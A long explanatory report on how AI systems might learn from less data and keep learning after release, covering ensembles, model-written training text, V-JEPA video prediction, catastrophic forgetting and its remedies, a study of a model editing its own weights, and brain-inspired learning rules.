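The second change was to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same text but start from different random weights, and average their predictions. This may help because text contains many clues to the next word, and each model happens to learn a different selection of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each had a lower loss than 3.43, the level a single model would approach at unlimited size. With unlimited size and unlimited members, the projected loss was 3.17,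 and the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion weights each, and the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match that one.

This method saves text but uses much more compute. If each of the five models makes 16 passes, as the researchers' rule of thumb implies, training them takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would pair 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million weights, which takes about 10,000 times less compute to train. The standard method in the comparison also uses far more compute than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would. Running the result need not take much compute, though. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate text, mixed it with the real text, and trained one model of 300 million weights on the mixture. That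 model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model that used all 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. Part of the saving came from better training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised a single model from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the 73-billion-token model was trained without them.

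### The best results of 2026

Researchers now compete on a benchmark called Slowrun, which fixes the training text at 100 million tokens of FineWeb and leaves compute almost unrestricted. Those tokens amount to about 75 million words, close to what a child hears. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a data efficiency of about 12.9, meaning that an ordinary training method would need about 12.9 times as much text to do as well.

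Their method trains an ensemble with less compute by taking all its members from one run instead of training each from scratch. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Raising the rate again pushes the model away from the solution it had settled on, so the next copy is different. After the first few copies, each new one also learns from the predictions of the one before. Finally, a program sets each copy's weight in the average using a small amount of held-out text.

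With 256 passes in total, this reached a factor of about 12, and with 960 passes it reached 12.9. A plain ensemble of eight models had already reached about 10 with the same 256 passes, 32 per model. The new techniques matched that ensemble after 56 passes, so they mostly save compute and do less to increase how much a model can learn from the text. The factors are larger than Kim and colleagues' partly because Slowrun uses a different reference model.

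Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, explain why some earlier attempts to trade compute for data went wrong. They start from an extended scaling law for a model with N weights that makes R passes over U different tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(UR)^b + P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are those of Hoffmann and colleagues, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term penalizes overfitting. It is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. Developers who followed this formula with fixed settings would have reached their lowest loss at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and then done worse as they used more compute.

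Baron and colleagues found that the best weight decay rises with model size and with the number of passes over the training data, growing about 1.6 times each time the passes double. When they adjusted weight decay by such rules and added ensembles, the loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens it fell below 3.20, compared with 3.35 for the earlier recipe, so the model's typical uncertainty about the next token was 14% lower. They fitted the rules on smaller runs and tested them on runs with up to 12 times as much compute.

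A factor of 12.9 is large for less than a year's work, but it makes 100 million tokens as useful as about 1.3 billion, still far short of trillions. On a logarithmic scale, it closes between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the data gap between a child and a language model. If it carried over to the largest models, it would postpone the text shortage by nearly four years. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that such gains stay about the same as the amount of text increases, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and making 960 passes over trillions of tokens would take an impractical amount of computation.

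### Text written by models

Another way to extend a limited supply of text is to have a model write more. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) again starts with 200 million tokens of real text. An existing model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. A small model trained on the real text and the rewrites predicted real web text as well as if it had seen 1.48 times as much real text, but the benefit levelled off at around 32 versions.

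The researchers did better when they kept related pieces together. They split each document into sections and had Llama write a short explanation of how each section leads to the next, which produced one very long document instead of many short ones. This raised the factor to 1.80, with fewer signs of levelling off.

Llama had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge contained in the text it generated. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work with a generator trained only on the same text as the student. They couldn't test this, because a model trained on so little text can't follow instructions to rewrite anything. A developer whose largest model has already been trained on all the available text has no generator trained on more.

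Training on a model's own output can also make later models worse, which researchers call model collapse. The 2025 experiments avoided it by mixing real and generated text, and a model trained on such a mixture outperformed the same-sized model that had generated the text. Generated text can help a model get more out of the data its developer already has, but it can't supply facts about the world that nobody recorded. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a program can check the answers, and each check adds information that wasn't in the text.

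### Predicting video without predicting pixels

The forum post also says that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text, and that scaling won't solve this. LeCun has worked on the problem for years. A network could in principle learn about the physical world by predicting the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next word. But most of a frame is unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and a network that has to predict pixels uses much of its capacity on that detail.

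LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. Training works as follows:

1. A program cuts a short clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, or representations.
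3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the representations of the hidden blocks, not their pixels.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct representations. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

If the encoder gave every clip the same representation, the predictor would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the copy in step 4 isn't trained directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the encoder's, so the encoder can't reduce the error simply by changing the representations being predicted to match the predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a model that learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

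A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 61,000 waking hours by the age of 14. V-JEPA 2 saw about 16 times as much video as that, so in hours of sight, the gap between child and machine is far smaller than it is in words. (A 14-year-old also understands a great deal more about objects.)

### From watching to acting

Video shows what happens but not what a robot must do to make it happen. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the trained encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next image from the current image, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

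To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program tries out many random movements in the predictor, measures how close each predicted outcome is to the representation of the goal, and samples new movements around the best ones. After several rounds, the arm makes the first movement of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again. In symbols, the program looks for the movements a that minimize

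‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖

where P is the predictor, s is the arm's position, z represents the current image and z_goal represents the goal.

The researchers tested this in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitation.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
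| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also tested Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. In one laboratory, Cosmos failed every time it tried to pick up an object and place it, and it took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every detail is wasteful.

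These tasks are simple, and the researchers helped the program with them. For picking up and placing, they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Prediction errors build up over many steps, so the method can't yet plan a long job by itself. V-JEPA 2 shows that a machine can learn from video with very little practice, which the forum post had ruled out, but it is a long way from clearing a kitchen table.

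### Robots that learn by imitation

Most of the training data for the rival approach comes from people who steer robots by remote control. A network learns to produce the movement the person made in the same situation, much as a language model learns to produce the next word. Octo had learned from more than a million recorded movement sequences before Assran and colleagues trained it further on the collection that their 62 hours came from. An imitating robot acts quickly because it doesn't have to plan, but in a situation that nobody demonstrated, it has no model for predicting the consequences of its actions.

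Octo's poor scores don't show which approach is better, because Octo dates from 2024 and imitation learning has so far had very little data compared with language models. A developer could pay 500 operators to record a million hours of demonstrations in about a year, which would cost little compared with a $35 billion data center. Getting enough variety is harder, since a million hours recorded with one arm at one table would be of little use to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

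Simulation is even cheaper. AlphaStar could practice for 60,000 years because StarCraft II is a computer program, and a simulated robot can drop a simulated cup any number of times. Claude Fable 5.2's large gain on RoboDojo shows how fast a general-purpose model can improve at controlling a simulated robot. But simulated cups and cloth behave only approximately like real ones, and a buyer can't tell from a simulation score how often the robot will drop a real cup.

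### A cost or a barrier?

The forum post concludes that machines that need thousands of times more data than people will never have enough, but this depends on how many people do the work. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a job and a machine needs 2,500 times as much, or 2.5 million hours. If 100,000 people do the job for 2,000 hours a year each, they produce that much experience in less than a week. Recording it would cost money and raise privacy problems, but there would be enough of it. If only 50 people do the job, they need 25 years, and by then the job will have changed.

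So AI systems can still learn common work, and anything a program can simulate, by using more examples. Poor sample efficiency is a barrier where the work changes faster than examples accumulate, unless the factor of 2,500 comes down. That figure comes from one game and a system that started with no general knowledge, so a model already trained on a wide range of data may need far fewer examples.

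A direct test would be to teach people and successive generations of models a skill that is missing from the training data and impossible to simulate, using the same limited material. If each generation needed fewer examples than the last, continued scaling would eventually remove the problem. If models kept getting better at everything else but still needed thousands of times more practice than a human beginner, Sutskever would have good evidence that something important is missing. The low-data experiments offer a second test, which is whether new methods can keep lowering the best loss achievable from 100 million tokens. If they stopped lowering it, however much compute they used, while more text still lowered it easily, then compute could no longer substitute for data. So far, new methods are still lowering the best loss.

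## Learning after training without forgetting

A model that could learn a job from a few examples would still need somewhere to keep what it learned. Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's weights before releasing it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that the weights don't change when a user tells the model it did a good job.

Freezing the weights has practical advantages. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's engineer Gabe Goodhart says that static weights help people trust a model, because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today". A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which raises problems of security and consistency. Separate weights for each user would also rule out batching, so the H100 in the earlier example would produce about 48 tokens a second instead of 14,000. (Small personal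 additions to a shared model would avoid most of this cost.)

The main scientific obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new material.

### How new learning overwrites old

For example, a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, might predict y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, with inputs (1, 1) and answer 2. The network has already learned it, with both weights at 1. Task B also has one example, with inputs (1, 0) and answer 3. The network predicts 1, which is 2 too low.

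Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. With a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ rises by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and w₂ does not change because its input is zero. The error on B falls from 2 to 1, but the network's answer to A rises from 2 to 3. If training on B continues, w₁ approaches 3 and the answer to A approaches 4.

The network can solve both A and B, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on B alone can't reach this solution, because nothing in B causes w₂ to change.

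Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first. Large language models forget too. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, cites experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as they trained on further instructions. The larger models in that range lost more. In other experiments, training on a series of new tasks also weakened the effects of safety training.

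Some of this loss is less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that a model sometimes keeps the underlying knowledge but stops applying it to the old task, and that freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents this. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's examples, apparently because a model that learns from its own attempts stays closer to its original behavior.

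### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It can be a problem even when the developer doesn't mind the network forgetting what it learned before.

A neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues showed how severe this can be in a 2024 Nature paper. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. They scored the network on the task it was currently learning, so forgetting earlier ones didn't count against it. In a preprint of the work, they reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. They also found loss of plasticity in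 reinforcement learning.

One cause is dead units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their summed input is negative. If a unit's weights drift so far that it outputs zero on every example, training no longer adjusts them. Weights can also grow so large that each adjustment makes little difference.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is a small change to backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. The program keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the units after it. Periodically, it gives a few units with very low scores new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the reset units don't affect the network's current answers, and it doesn't replace them again for a while, so they have time to become useful. With this change, the network kept learning through thousands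 of tasks.

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The Nature results don't establish that, because they are about learning new tasks rather than retaining old ones. In the two-weight example, both weights are in use, so continual backpropagation would have no idle unit to replace, and training on B would still spoil the answer to A.

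### Remedies inside the network

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, slows down changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. During training on task B, it adds a penalty to the loss:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on B, and wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance from how strongly the network's predictions on A change when the weight changes. The developer chooses the constant λ to set how much A matters relative to B.

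In the example, both weights are equally important to A. With λ = 1, training ends at a compromise where the answers to both tasks are off by 1. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it penalizes raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount, even though this would leave the answer to A unchanged. Each new task adds more penalties, until few weights can change freely.

Gradient projection allows only weight changes that preserve earlier answers. In this example, it moves w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leads straight to the solution for both tasks. But A and B together then determine both weights, so any weight change for a third task would alter an earlier answer. A large network can change its weights in far more directions, but it also has far more earlier answers to preserve.

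Replay mixes old examples with new ones. Training that alternates between A and B also reaches the joint solution. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which mixing in a small share of the original text and temporarily raising the learning rate let models with up to 10 billion weights learn new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. Replay is probably the most dependable remedy, but it requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. A company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't have that data.

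A developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. In the example, a third weight, set to 2 and active only for B, would correct the answer to B without changing the answer to A. But the network has to identify which task it is given, and each addition makes it larger. Training on B also can't improve performance on A, because the old weights are frozen.

| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
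|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, λ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient projection | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Replay of A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Extra weight for B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Replay also has a counterpart in biology. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why the brain uses both the hippocampus and the neocortex for memory. The neocortex stores many memories in the same connections, which helps it generalize across them. But changing those connections quickly for one memory would damage others, so the neocortex has to learn slowly from a mixture of old and new experiences. The hippocampus records each experience quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little. It later replays these experiences, particularly during sleep, and the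 neocortex gradually absorbs them. According to the theory, no single system could both record individual experiences quickly and generalize well across them.

### Google's Nested Learning and sleep framework

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A transformer's attention mechanism draws on the text in its context and starts afresh with each new context, while its feedforward layers hold much of what it learned in training and never change afterwards. The paper describes these as two ends of a scale, from constant updating to none, and proposes adding parts that update at rates in between.

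Their continuum memory system is a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C stays fixed for C steps, then changes by the sum of the adjustments calculated over those steps. Fast blocks adapt to recent material but soon lose it. Slower blocks may still hold that material because they change less often, so the network can partly recover it. The researchers combined this system with a component that learns how to update itself, and named the result Hope.

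The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports results for models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged about 58% on standard benchmarks, compared with 52% for a transformer and 57% for Titans, an earlier memory design. These benchmarks measure ordinary language ability, so the scores are weak evidence about forgetting. Goodhart thought Google's results didn't resolve the problem, though they suggested that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

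Two of the same researchers, Behrouz and Hashemi, reached a similar conclusion with colleagues in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026). They say Hope's design can only postpone forgetting, because it has to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights. They add a sleep phase, in which the model takes in little or no new material and moves what it recently learned into more stable blocks.

When an update would overwrite some of a fast block's contents, the program calculates the update but doesn't apply it yet. It first adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those weights, using text the model generates, until the model with the update gives the same outputs as the model without it. The program then applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights for reuse. This combines two older remedies, since the new weights act as an added module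 and the generated text serves as replay.

In a second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model trains on more text that it writes itself. This text is practice material about what the model has just learned, and randomly chosen components of the model mix in unrelated knowledge. The program selects the most promising pieces, trains a temporary copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for the pieces that improved the copy's test results.

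To test whether this makes a model remember facts, the researchers trained one on passages of text and then asked it questions about the passages without showing them again. They compared sleep with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

| Method | Correct after 1 passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passage | 33.4% | 32.0% |
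| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Without dreaming, most of the improvement disappears, which fits the earlier finding that models learn more from a text when they also train on rewritten versions of it. The method scores two or three points higher than SEAL. Even immediately after training on the answers, the best version got more than half the questions wrong.

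The results on forgetting are more encouraging. Models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training, one after the other. Models that relied on their context alone did much worse than when they learned each language separately. Ordinary training caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one language. With three stages of consolidation, Hope translated both nearly as well as when it learned them separately.

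Two languages and 200 passages are a small test for a system meant to learn for years. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights in the experiments where the paper reports model size. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the extra weights into the network from the start and activating them as needed, but that supply is finite, and the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* corrects a popular claim that the model improves itself without supervision. The method works within a fixed design, under training rules that people set.

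### A model that edits its own weights

All of these methods use training to change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, a set of its own graded answers to mathematics problems, and a Python workspace that blocked every training tool. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times to test changes or inspect its internal states. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' program tested the edit on reserved problems and reported the result, and the model then decided whether to go ahead.

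The model submitted an edit in three of eight such sessions. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, the original model was right 57.2% of the time. The edited versions scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, though the gain to 57.8% could easily be chance. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 of the network's layers. According to the model, this makes those layers discard old information sooner, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

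That edit seems to have made Qwen repeat itself less without improving its mathematics. Qwen often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, which counted as a wrong answer. The edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. Among the answers that finished, accuracy was about 86% both before and after the edit. The researchers measured these gains only on mathematics problems, so the results don't show whether the edits damaged other skills.

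The gains in Fan and colleagues' eight sessions don't accumulate, because every session started again from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. They say that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions. The three scores did come in rising order, but three unrelated scores would do so one time in six.

They also claim that the ability emerges with scale. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion version eventually withdrew its changes, while the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But each of these models had only one session on its own weights, and all belong to one family. The 27-billion version also ended without an improvement in the only session where it had the same token limit as the smaller ones. Its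 successful sessions used shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

The repair experiment gives better evidence that the model can diagnose a fault. The researchers copied the network and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, identified the right matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also limited those in 19 healthy matrices. This restored the copy's accuracy to 33%. Limiting only the damaged matrix's values would have restored it to 55%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, found no independent replication of any of these results by 26 November, ten days after the paper appeared.

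### Notes, long contexts and new versions

Commercial systems mostly avoid the problem by storing new information outside the weights. A program can search a collection of documents and put relevant passages into the model's context, or the model can keep notes between sessions. Hou and colleagues add libraries of skills, in which a model saves procedures that worked and reuses them later. Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework* still describes deployed language models as "largely static".

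Notes help a model only if it chooses well what to write down. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this with the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had written 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. Fable 5 is a much better model in general, so its notes probably explain only part of the difference.

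A second experiment kept the model and its folder of notes the same. Claude had wrongly noted that a building stood on the far side of a mountain, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then had the model review its notes between sessions, which the company also calls dreaming, although it changes no weights. Claude compared the notes with a full log of the game, found the mistake and corrected it. It then reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is one episode in one game, but it shows an advantage of notes: a model or a person can read them and fix a specific error.

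Some people think that better versions of these workarounds will make continual learning unnecessary. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, sets out their case, despite its title. Like Amodei, they expect much longer contexts to help. Developers also replace their models often, so a model doesn't have to keep learning for years. Each new version can train on old and new data together, which is a form of replay on a very large scale.

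*Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog post, takes the contrary view that storing an experience differs from learning from it. A system that already has every skill it needs can manage by storing and looking up information, but one that lacks a skill has to change how it handles new cases. The post regards context and retrieval as workarounds that only create an illusion of memory. It adds that nobody can forecast when continual learning will arrive, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Sutton's "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarizes it, leads to a similar conclusion. If the world is far more complex than any agent, the agent's approximations will always need updating.

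The post underrates context, since models do learn new patterns from examples in a prompt. But the translation experiment suggests that this ability is limited, at least in small models, when a model has several large things to learn. Notes work best for facts, rules and procedures that people can write down. Skills that many customers need are better suited to retraining, because the developer can gather examples and spread the cost. Neither method helps much with a skill that is hard to describe and specific to one workplace, such as the sense Patel's editors have of what his audience likes. The next general model won't have that skill, and the workplace may have too few examples to train its own model.

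Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Nothing published by late November shows a leading model that keeps learning skills by updating its weights after release. Even if a method worked, developers would have to decide how often to let a model change, because safety tests done before an update may not apply after it.

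## What neuroscience could contribute

Brains learn throughout life while keeping most of their existing skills, and they use little data or power. AI has advanced a lot without the understanding of brains that Allen and Greaves thought it needed, but learning continually and learning from few examples, which animals can do, are still unsolved problems in AI.

### What AI has already taken from brain research

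The clearest success is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Others responded to the same edge anywhere in a larger area, as if they combined the outputs of many neurons of the first kind. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers modeled on these two types of neuron. LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet was a much larger network of the same kind.

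This design greatly reduces the number of weights. A layer that connects every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to 10,000 units has 100 million weights. If each unit receives just a 5 × 5 patch and all units use the same detector, the layer has only 25 weights. A network with fewer weights usually needs fewer training examples.

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of studies of how animals learn from rewards, and it later helped to explain the brain. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, a program learns the value V of each situation, meaning the reward it expects from then on. After each step, it calculates an error:

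δ = r + γ·V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward it has just received and γ is a discount on later rewards. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that δ closely matches the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, these neurons fire when the animal receives unexpected juice (δ = 1, if the juice is worth 1). Once a light reliably precedes the juice, they fire at the light, and the juice itself no longer affects their firing (δ = 1 − 1 = 0). If the juice then fails to come, their firing drops below its normal rate (δ = −1).

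*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) uses both cases to argue for more research that combines neuroscience and AI. It also says that attention in neural networks was "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. The link is indeed loose, since the transformer's attention mechanism developed from work on machine translation, where a network had to find which words of the original sentence mattered for the next word of the translation. The rest of the transformer came mostly from engineering. Zador and colleagues observe that neuroscience now influences AI less than it used to, and that the findings AI does use are often decades old.

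### How a brain might work out what to change

Credit assignment means working out which connections in a network should change to reduce an error. A brain could send one overall signal to every neuron, as it does with dopamine, and strengthen the connections that were active before a success. But in a large network, each neuron has only a small effect on the outcome, and separating that effect from those of the other neurons takes many trials. Backpropagation avoids this by calculating a separate error for every unit.

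Suppose a network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₀x and then into an output y = Wh, where W₀ and W are tables of weights. If e is the error in the output, backpropagation changes the first table in proportion to

Wᵀe · xᵀ

The term Wᵀe sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. In a brain, each neuron would need information about the strength of its connections to other cells, but signals that travel back along nerve fibers are far too slow to carry it. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, adds that backpropagation is also hard to reconcile with the brain because it separates learning from ordinary use in a way that brains probably don't.

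*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) introduced feedback alignment, a simple method that avoids weight transport by replacing Wᵀ with a table of fixed random weights, B. The feedback, Be, is useful as long as it points within 90 degrees of the direction that backpropagation would use, and training tends to bring the two directions closer.

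A chain of two weights shows why it works. The input is 1, the hidden unit's value is u times the input, and the output is w times that value. The target is 1, and the network starts with u = 0, w = −0.5 and a fixed feedback weight of 1. Because the feedback weight and w have opposite signs, the first adjustment moves the output away from the target. With a learning rate of 0.5, u rises to 0.5 and the output falls from 0 to −0.25. But now that u is positive, the ordinary rule for w increases w. After two more adjustments, w is 0.49, the same sign as the feedback weight, and the output is 0.85.

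In a test on handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation. It still matched backpropagation's 2.4% after Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the connections in W and B. However, *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that feedback alignment performs worse as networks get deeper. Feedback alignment makes it more plausible that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but it gives AI developers no reason to switch, because a computer can simply look up W.

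Prospective configuration is more interesting for AI because it might learn better than backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge et al., 2024) uses the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. Backpropagation reduces the weights that led it to expect the sound, but some of those weights also helped it predict the smell. The next time it sees the river, the bear therefore expects the smell of salmon less strongly, which is a small case of catastrophic forgetting.

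Under prospective configuration, the network's activity first settles into a state that fits what the bear heard and smelled. The weights then change to make that state more likely next time. Suppose the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both sound and smell, and all three weights are 1. Backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.64, but also lowers the expected smell from 1 to 0.80.

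With prospective configuration, the hidden unit's value h first settles where it minimizes the total mismatch:

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The three terms compare h with the value predicted from the river, with the absent sound and with the smell. Their sum is smallest at h = 2/3, where the predicted smell of salmon is a third too low, so learning strengthens the connection to smell and weakens the other two. A learning rate of 0.5 lowers the expected sound by about the same amount, to 0.65, but lowers the expected smell only to 0.93.

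Song and colleagues report that this method beat backpropagation when networks had to learn from one example at a time, from limited data or from several tasks in turn. Animals face these conditions, which resemble the problems AI hasn't solved. The tests used small networks, though, and the network's activity has to settle before each change of weights, which takes extra computation. Developers of large models also average each adjustment over an enormous batch of examples, so they have less need for a method that learns well from single examples.

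### What recordings from living brains show

Until recently, neuroscientists couldn't test whether individual neurons receive their own error signals, because nobody knew what any one neuron contributed to a task. Mark Harnett's group at MIT invented a task in which they decided what each neuron contributed. They used a microscope and a computer to connect eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. Mice received a sugary reward for reaching the target, and within a week they had learned to reach it more often.

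The researchers compared activity in each neuron's cell body with activity in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. When the pattern was moving towards the target, dendritic activity was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When the pattern was moving away, this reversed. The mice didn't learn the task when the researchers suppressed these dendritic signals. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, which describes the February 2026 Nature paper.

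An earlier version of the paper, Francioni, Tang and colleagues' *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), gives reasons for caution. The main experiment used six mice. A program could use the dendritic signals to predict with 57% accuracy whether a mouse would succeed on a trial, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, while standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't yet know how much these signals change connections between neurons and how much they just help the animal perform the task at that moment.

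O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex can learn from changes in its own activity, without separate error signals. On his theory, a cortical network first settles on a prediction, and about a tenth of a second later the outcome arrives and changes the network's activity. The change in a neuron's activity is its error, so a connection should strengthen if activity rises and weaken if it falls.

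O'Reilly cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that tested this on pairs of neurons outside a living animal. They stimulated the neurons at 25 or 50 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, then kept or switched the rate for another tenth. Going from 25 to 50 strengthened the connection, going from 50 to 25 weakened it, and a constant rate had no lasting effect. If neurons strengthened their connection by being active together, as the traditional view holds, constant stimulation at 50 should have strengthened it most. The result is good evidence for one part of his theory, but it doesn't show that a whole cortex uses the rule to assign credit.

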